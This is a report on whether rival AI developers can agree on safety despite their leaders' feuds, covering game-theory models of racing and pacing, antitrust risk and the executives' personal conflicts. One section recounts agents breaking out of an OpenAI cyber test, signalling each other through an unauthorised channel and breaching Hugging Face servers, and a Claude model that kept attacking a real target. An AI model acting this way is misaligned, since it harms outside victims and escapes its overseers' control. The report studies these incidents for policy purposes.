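# Whether and how rival AI developers can coordinate on safety when their leaders are in conflict

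## Who the rivals are, what they share and what coordination means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 five stand out. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many sources still call by its older name, xAI, makes Grok. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, makes the Muse models. An agreement among these five would not bind capable developers elsewhere, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

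Each of the five companies can race, which means advancing capabilities as fast as it can, or pace, which means holding progress to a rate that safety work can match. A company that paces alone risks losing customers to rivals that race. This risk is the basic reason to want coordination, but several of the people who would have to agree to it openly distrust one another.

### What the companies compete for

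The five sell similar products to overlapping sets of customers, and they compete for capital, computing power and staff. Anthropic filed in late 2026 to sell shares to the public, at an expected valuation above $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Meta hired one man away from Apple with a pay package above $200 million, according to a report cited in Felstead's legal paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Government work is a newer area of competition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four reversed course and began to seek defence partnerships, as reviewers noted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

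The rivals also buy from one another. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about $2.7 billion a month, so the full bill from this one rival would exceed its revenue unless Anthropic keeps growing. Anthropic also rents computing from Google, and it told investors that cloud providers with their own models might favour those models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. SpaceXAI therefore has a reason to want Anthropic solvent, but it could also use Anthropic's dependence to put pressure on it.

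The five differ in their safety practices, at least as outsiders grade them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade, with Meta in fourth place. The grades reflect the institute's own priorities, but if they are roughly right, a common standard would require much more of SpaceXAI than of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI could reasonably suspect that its rivals knew this.

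### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers publish and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction.)

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents stuck on very hard test problems got out and looked for answers elsewhere. They shared discoveries through an unauthorised channel and, from 11 July, gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

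Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked it to the intrusion a day later, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI could have known sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and testing resumed. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe it as the first verified public case in which AI models, acting on their own from start to finish, compromised a third party that had nothing to do with the test.

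Rivals and former colleagues first asked OpenAI for facts. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the rival start-up Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, five weeks after its admission. The chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones.

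The most instructive response came from Anthropic, which began searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached before publication had noticed anything. One company's disclosure had therefore led a competitor, within three days, to find accidents that had gone undetected for up to three months. Anthropic urged other developers to run the same check.

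The same post also shows the rivalry. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed: it had gone looking for them, its models had used an open connection whereas OpenAI's had broken out, and it judged the fault to be closer to an operational mistake than to bad conduct by the model. That last judgement is a little generous, because by Anthropic's own account one of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real.

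### How one company's accident harms the others

Part of the shared risk is physical. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and by the end of September Google and Meta had confirmed containment failures of their own, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's fear, and he has a policy to promote. But if anything like it happened, the servers and customers of all five companies would be exposed, whichever company had trained the agents.

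Whether rivals share public trust is harder to establish. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI, referring to AI in general rather than one firm's product. Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring reputational damage and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models did no harm, according to a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in such filings, so the passage is evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously but little evidence of how likely it is.

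The evidence is better on regulation. After the summer's incidents the White House called in Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026), which led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models from all five. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. On 10 November the Australian government released the recommendations of its review of that incident and announced plans for binding safety rules, with a new regulator and penalties, for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in the country (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The rules are still proposals, and OpenAI's agent was probably not their only cause, since other incidents had occurred by then. But Google,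 Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, which had no part in the Australian breach, would face the same obligations as OpenAI.

An accident at one developer does not harm them all equally. A company with a cleaner record can win customers from a rival in trouble, and Anthropic's list of differences seems partly meant to attract those customers. Each developer has an interest in preventing the others' accidents, but it has a stronger interest in preventing its own.

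### Four forms of cooperation

Felstead lists seven ways in which AI developers could work together, including pooling computing power and jointly building test models. Four matter most here because the companies have tried them or publicly proposed them. They are ordered roughly by how much a competitor would have to give up, from least to most.

**Sharing incident information** takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members as of 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to exchange certain kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists these as vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. A developer's own containment failure is not a separate category,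 though it might fit under vulnerabilities. Outsiders know little about how the exchange works in practice. It also differs from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) records that presenters drew this distinction at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute.

**Testing each other's models** means letting a competitor look for faults. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. Both tested only models that were already public, as Felstead points out, so they could not catch problems before release, but they also revealed little to each other. In September 2026, Musk proposed that rivals test one another's models before release. That would be more useful, but the tester would learn what a competitor was about to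 sell.

A company that adopts **common safety standards** gives up some control over its own release decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is modeled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites later reports that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, and went ahead on their own when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta and SpaceXAI are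 not among the three, and a standard puts the companies that follow it at a greater disadvantage when strong competitors stay outside it.

**Limits on pace** restrict how fast companies can develop AI, which is what they compete on. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a strict version in 2023, which Felstead summarises. Under their proposal, assessors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and rivals that learn of the failure stop work on similar models too. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds. Amodei's version, one of several calls for a slower pace in September 2026, is milder and would limit the rate of progress without stopping training. Rivals would still need a way to check each other's compliance, so his plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing,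 employee-like access to a developer.

The order is not strict. A really damaging incident report can cost more than a friendly round of testing.

### Coordination and collusion

Coordination here means that rivals adjust their behavior in response to one another, with or without an explicit agreement. Anthropic's search of its test records counts as coordination, although OpenAI never asked for it. Collusion is a narrower term for an agreement between competitors that unlawfully restrains competition. In the United States, the main prohibition is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

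A good motive does not make an agreement of the first kind lawful. Felstead gives the example of two laboratories that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford safety research; a court could treat that as price fixing. On his reading, a developer that pauses on its own is legally safe because there is no agreement, but a contract among developers to pause together runs a considerable risk because it looks like a restriction of output. He reasons from cases about college sport and medicines, among others, and a court might see AI safety differently. For now, a joint pause carries the greatest legal risk of any form of cooperation, and it also requires the largest sacrifice from competitors.

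### Conveners, facilitators and mediators

People often use the same name for three different roles in such talks. A convener invites the parties and hosts them, as King Charles did in September 2026 when he brought leaders of frontier AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland. A facilitator is neutral and runs the discussion, but neither decides nor proposes terms. For example, a professional chair might make sure that Meta's safety lead gets to finish a point, then write up every option without ranking them. A mediator may also carry messages, propose terms or apply pressure. For example, a retired judge might meet OpenAI and SpaceXAI separately, then suggest a testing rule that neither had offered.

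One body can hold more than one of these roles, and a convener does not have to be neutral. The companies may be represented by their chief executives, called principals, or by senior staff who negotiate for them, called deputies. If governments, independent experts and civil society take part alongside the companies, the process is a multi-stakeholder forum.

### Whether they can agree, and whether the process matters

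Whether the companies can agree at all is a separate question from whether the way someone runs the talks changes the result. The first depends on whether any set of terms leaves each company better off than it would be outside the agreement. If SpaceXAI, for example, would gain by racing whatever the others did, no facilitator could talk it into limiting its pace. But five companies might all prefer some agreement and still fail to reach it, because an executive hears a sound proposal from a person he distrusts and assumes it is a tactic. Researchers who study teams would call that relationship conflict, which is personal dislike or distrust between the people deciding, as opposed to task conflict, which is disagreement about the substance.

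The White House meeting of 3 December 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the two. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a voluntary accord that the companies had already signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Perhaps each company wanted the others bound and would have accepted those dates from any host, or perhaps they accepted only because this host can regulate them. To find out, one would have to watch the same companies negotiate under a different host, or look at rivals in other industries who have done so.

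## Working out whether the companies have reason to agree

The first step in getting rival developers to agree on safety is to ask what each company would do if it could count on the others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to work this out. Its models are much simpler than the industry, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

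### A two-company game

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs for each combination of choices, and they cover everything it cares about, including profit and survival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

A company that is sure what its rival will do does best by doing the same. If the rival shows restraint, the company gets 4 by showing restraint and 3 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. So there are two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which neither company gains by changing its choice alone: both show restraint, or both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

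Suppose the company is unsure what its rival will do, and gives it a probability p of restraining. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if p is at least two-thirds. At even odds, the company expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If both companies reason this way, they get 2 each, although both would have preferred 4 and neither wanted to cheat.

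If a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each company then does better by racing, whether its rival restrains (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so even certainty that the rival will restrain gives it no reason to do the same.

To work out which game the companies are in, we should ask what a company would do if it knew that all the others would stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and experts cited by Fortune (2026) both stress the disadvantage of slowing down alone. But a company that does so gets 0 in both games, so we can't use that disadvantage to distinguish them.

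At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if his rivals would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer: "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer a pause, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer describes a stag hunt. But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to give the same answer, since he gains whenever his rivals restrain themselves.

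The same companies may also face different games depending on what they are asked to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Its classification is plausible, though it isn't evidence about companies. A company gains little by being the only one to refuse to share incident reports, but it may gain a lot by being the only one to speed up.

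A third possibility is what game theorists call deadlock, in which each company would rather they both race than both hold back, so they have nothing to agree about. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In any one round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk passes about 13%, both would do better by playing safe, even though unsafe play still has the higher payoff in every round. Whether the companies are in deadlock therefore depends partly on how large the danger is.

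### Where the argument came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level, so a winner that takes half the possible precautions has a 50% chance of disaster.

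Suppose each AI team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and each sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%, while with five, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams each see the other's success as only half as bad as a disaster, both choose full safety, so hostility between leaders could in principle matter a great deal.

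In this model, if the two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities before choosing how many precautions to take, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because a team that is only slightly ahead cuts precautions to keep its lead.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the broader argument to companies. All three then worked at OpenAI. They argued that many developers would like to take more care than competition allows, which makes responsible development a collective action problem: each would do its part if the others did. They named five conditions that help. Four of them correspond to the four payoffs in the two-company game:

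- A larger shared gain from cooperating raises the 4.
- Less exposure when others fail to cooperate raises the 0.
- Less advantage from exploiting others lowers the 3.
- A larger shared loss when nobody cooperates lowers the 2.

Moving any one of these numbers by one point in the direction shown lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one half. The fifth condition is trust, which is the probability p itself. A convener who cannot raise trust can therefore look for ways to reduce how much trust the companies need.

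Askell and her co-authors assumed for most of the paper that companies care only about profit, which they did not believe but chose as a pessimistic case. They also warned that treating companies this way can lead them to behave that way. Their argument depends on being first bringing at least a moderate advantage, which they did not claim to have shown. If customers can easily switch to a later and better model, companies gain less by racing.

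### When companies can slow down and speed up again

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models companies that can do both.

Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Each company's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate slower than full-speed development. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which stays level or increases as the company's capability rises further above the threshold. A disaster permanently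 ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

This example shows when pacing together is worth more than racing together. Both companies start level with each other and with the safety threshold, and they discount future profits at 0.15 a year. If both race, each company's profit grows at 0.10 a year, after subtracting the harm from its rival's progress. Safety advances at half the full development speed.

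If both companies pace, they stay on the threshold, where there is no risk and profits grow at 0.05 a year instead of 0.10. Each company's future profits are then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race under a constant hazard h, the multiple is 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h). That is 20 with no hazard, 10 with a hazard of 0.05, and about 6.7 with a hazard of 0.10. So pacing together is better for the companies only if racing carries a hazard above 0.05, or roughly a one-in-twenty chance of disaster each year.

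That comparison covers only the two companies' joint preference. Each company's own choice depends on two cutoffs, which Fudenberg and Koh derive separately. Here g is the speed of safety progress, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. The 0.10 in the example is α − β.

**Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.** A company that races alone faces the same danger as if both raced, because the danger depends on the leading company, but its rival is weaker. Racing therefore always gets it at least as much as it would get if both raced. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, any pacing arrangement collapses. In the example, this cutoff is 0.05, the same figure as before.

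**Pacing is stable and permanent racing is unstable when the hazard is above (1 − g)α.** A company in the lead would then rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. The example has not yet set α, but if α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the cutoff is 0.10.

**Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both stable.** Each company will do whatever it expects the other to do. This is the stag hunt again, but here it follows from profits and danger instead of being assumed.

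A company that slows down recovers some of its lost profit only if its rival slows down too, because the rival then stops reducing its profits. The two cutoffs therefore differ by (1 − g)β, so fiercer competition (a larger β) widens the range of hazards in which the outcome depends on the companies' expectations.

The paper gives an example from this middle range, with different numbers, in which a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. By the same formulas, two level companies that paced together would each get 16% more than if they raced together. Each would turn down a small risk for the chance of a much larger gain, and would be right to do so if it expected the other to race.

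Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater and the companies are more patient. But it may no longer be worthwhile if capabilities are already far ahead of safety. In the same example with a hazard of 0.08, two equally advanced companies above the threshold would have to pause while safety caught up, and they would still be exposed to danger during the wait. The formulas put the longest wait worth accepting at about 2.3 years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both companies do better by continuing to race.

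The model has only two companies, which are identical and know the hazard exactly. Real executives don't know it exactly, and they probably disagree widely about it. The model also counts only the companies' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that leaders who also care about harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

### What a company can see of its rivals

A company can often hide its most capable model for months before release. The September paper models this with a fixed lag, during which a company's new capabilities are invisible to its rival and bring neither profit nor danger. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out, which gives it a lasting lead of (1 − g) times the lag. In the example, a year of secret racing gives a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress.

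How much the lag matters depends on the hazard. Where the hazard is too low for pacing, openness cannot create an incentive to pace. Where it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. In between, pacing survives if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about two years at a hazard of 0.06, but only about two and a half months at 0.051. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the lag.

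Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models how trust affects whether companies stop. In the model, a company that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At medium trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. At high trust, two companies that are willing to stop will very probably do so. If the delay is too long, racing forever can still be an equilibrium even when each company knows the other is rational, because a company that stops first falls behind before its rival can respond.

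Faster news does not always help, though. It makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a company loses by racing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both companies wait for that, neither stops. In one numerical example with a fixed and fairly low level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection at first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together. Detection must then become about four times faster still before stopping first is worthwhile.

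This need not contradict the 2013 finding that information increases danger, because the models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can learn how close the race is before making a single choice. In the later models, companies can learn whether a rival is keeping to its side of the agreement while they can still react. A convener would want more information about compliance and should be careful with information about the race, but the same report on a hidden AI model may supply both.

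### How much of the race comes from competition

In a November working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of these forces. The paper covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

In Gan's model, each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake. Gan compares this race with a common rule that gives every company the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

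| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
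| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule would nearly halt capability research, which no company has offered to do. A convener could more realistically ask for the version with a 12-month limit, but that version still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

A racing company delays less than it would under the common rule for two reasons. It is competing for the prize, and it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since the rest falls on its two rivals. Gan measures both effects by the cut in hazard a company would need before it accepted one more month of delay. Under the common rule, that cut is 0.25% a month, the cost of waiting for profits. For a racing company it is about 8.3%: the same 0.25%, another 0.50% because it ignores its rivals' losses, and 7.5% because of the contest.

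Competition's share of the extra danger depends on which of two forces one removes first: the contest between the companies, or their failure to count the full danger of their own research. If the contest goes first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If the companies first start to count the full danger, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the total gap. Averaged over the two orders, competition's share is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed.

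The split also depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. If the chance is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average.

None of these numbers is a forecast, and the directions of the effects deserve more confidence than their sizes. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that figure, so the large role of the contest partly reflects that assumption. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed share.

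Adding companies makes each one race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the danger. This assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own fixed danger, the pressure on each one doesn't necessarily keep rising, but total danger still increases in the cases Gan calculated, for one to five companies.

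One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The other two companies create most of the danger, and they are still racing each other.

A voluntary promise by all three to limit their speed would not hold in this model either, since each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a promise can hold, mainly because companies in their model can see a rival cheat and race in response. Gan's companies choose only once, so they cannot respond if a rival cheats. Whether real companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may depend largely on whether they can detect cheating in time to react.

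Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. Because the accord does not limit speed, each company gains as much from speeding up as before. If the accord led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would still race and put all the rest into capability research, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%.

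### Could a few executives simply agree?

This much theory may seem excessive for a problem that involves so few people. Grace (2026) points out in *An easy coordination problem?* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all described AI as a grave danger, and that all four are rich, powerful and clever. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they decided on it together. She suspects that they have not tried very hard: "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this."

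She has a point. In the stag hunt, only the companies' expectations of each other keep them from the better outcome, and a conversation can change those expectations. The four people involved can also meet in person, which isn't possible in most collective action problems.

But a promise alone is weak evidence that a company will hold back, even in the stag hunt. A company that intends to race still wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2, so it would make the same promise as a company that meant it. The promise is more believable if the company would lose something by breaking it, or if others could quickly see that it had.

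This is harder with more companies. Suppose five companies face the payoffs of the two-company game, and one company racing is enough to make restraint not worthwhile for the others. Each then has reason to hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that all four others will. If they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to hold back. Grace's list also leaves out Meta, and on the Chinese side she considers only the country's leader, whom she thinks the executives could approach.

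Replies in the discussion thread *An easy coordination problem* raise two further doubts. The first is that an executive could sincerely agree to slow down and then lose the authority to do it. Altman's, Amodei's and Hassabis's power may depend on their companies' continued progress, while Musk owns more of his company but still needs investors who expect growth. The second is that a company might prefer a 49% chance of winning everything, with a 2% chance of destroying the world, to a guaranteed half share. If so, no arrangement that lets its rivals survive would satisfy it. These are anonymous commenters' guesses about other people's motives, but a convener would need to find out whether they are true.

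Some people inside the companies think coordination needs more than good will. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder, Amodei signed it too. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the ability to slow down if necessary and argues that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist. Grace may be right that the executives could reach an agreement in principle quite quickly, but each would still need a way to know that the others were keeping it.

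### Where talks can change the result

Talks should help most in the middle range, where racing and pacing are both stable. Each company there already has a reason to pace if the others do, and needs only more confidence that they will. A meeting can supply some of that confidence, especially if it produces promises that take effect only when others join, or a way for companies to check on one another. These conclusions about talks are inferred from the models, and none of the papers tested them on real negotiations.

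Below the middle range, talks cannot supply the missing incentive. Something else, such as a law, liability for accidents or large customers who insist on safety, has to change what a company gains or loses. Above the middle range, a leading company has reason to slow down anyway, and talks mostly help it do so sooner.

A convener could try to place each company by asking it privately whether it would restrain itself if it were certain that all the others would, and whether it would if it were certain that they would not. Answering yes to the first question and no to the second suggests that the company is in the middle range. Answering no to both suggests that only racing is stable for it. Since a company that intends to race has reason to answer yes to the first question, the convener should compare the answers with what the company has done when restraint meant giving something up.

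The answers will depend on how dangerous the executives think racing is, and that can change quickly. Many of the public calls for a slower pace came after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The attack may have made racing seem dangerous enough to move some companies into the middle range, though companies under public criticism had other reasons to sound cautious. Others may not have moved. If four of the five would slow down only if everyone did, and SpaceXAI would race regardless, the convener's first task would be to change SpaceXAI's incentives or find a measure that the other four would adopt without it.

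## Judging how far personal conflict stands in the way

Hostility between their leaders may stop the companies from agreeing even when they have reason to. Musk has taken Altman to court, and Amodei has described Altman to his whole staff as a liar. A convener has to judge how much of this hostility would hinder a deal and how much is ordinary competition expressed rudely.

### Musk and Altman

Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018, according to KUCB's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He launched xAI in 2023 and sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, the following year.

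Musk says that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by turning the non-profit to which he had given $38 million into a business and growing rich from it. OpenAI says that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, resented how well the company did without him, and sued to hurt a competitor. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Altman testified he felt Musk "had abandoned us", and that the public attacks were extremely painful because he had respected Musk so much.

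In the three-week trial in Oakland, California, Musk sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise, so each man can still believe his own version. Musk said he would appeal.

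Musk's company xAI also lost a case against OpenAI in June. A judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to steal trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed.

Altman nevertheless says he would "of course" work with Musk. He said so in one of two interviews that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026, after calling Musk a "bully" who respects only people who hit back, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*. He also stressed how willing his whole company was. Vanity Fair disclosed that its parent company has a content deal with OpenAI, as Stan (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. An offer in a magazine is easy to make, but it would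 be embarrassing to withdraw, and a convener could hold Altman to it.

### Amodei and Altman

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020, with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, to found Anthropic. Daniela Amodei has said the founders left because they wanted to pursue their own vision of safety and responsibility, according to Expansión's *La paradoja de Dario Amodei* (2026).

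A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, based on interviews with people at both companies, also describes a long struggle over power and credit. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

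Altman had complaints too. When he promoted Dario Amodei in 2019, he told the board that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. A few months later, Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive. Daniela called her into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Before leaving OpenAI, Dario said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

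The quarrel was partly about substance. In 2017 Brockman suggested raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting. OpenAI has since said that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling the technology to any country, according to 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's 2026 article in The Atlantic. This task conflict, a disagreement about funding, became one more reason for Amodei to distrust the people involved.

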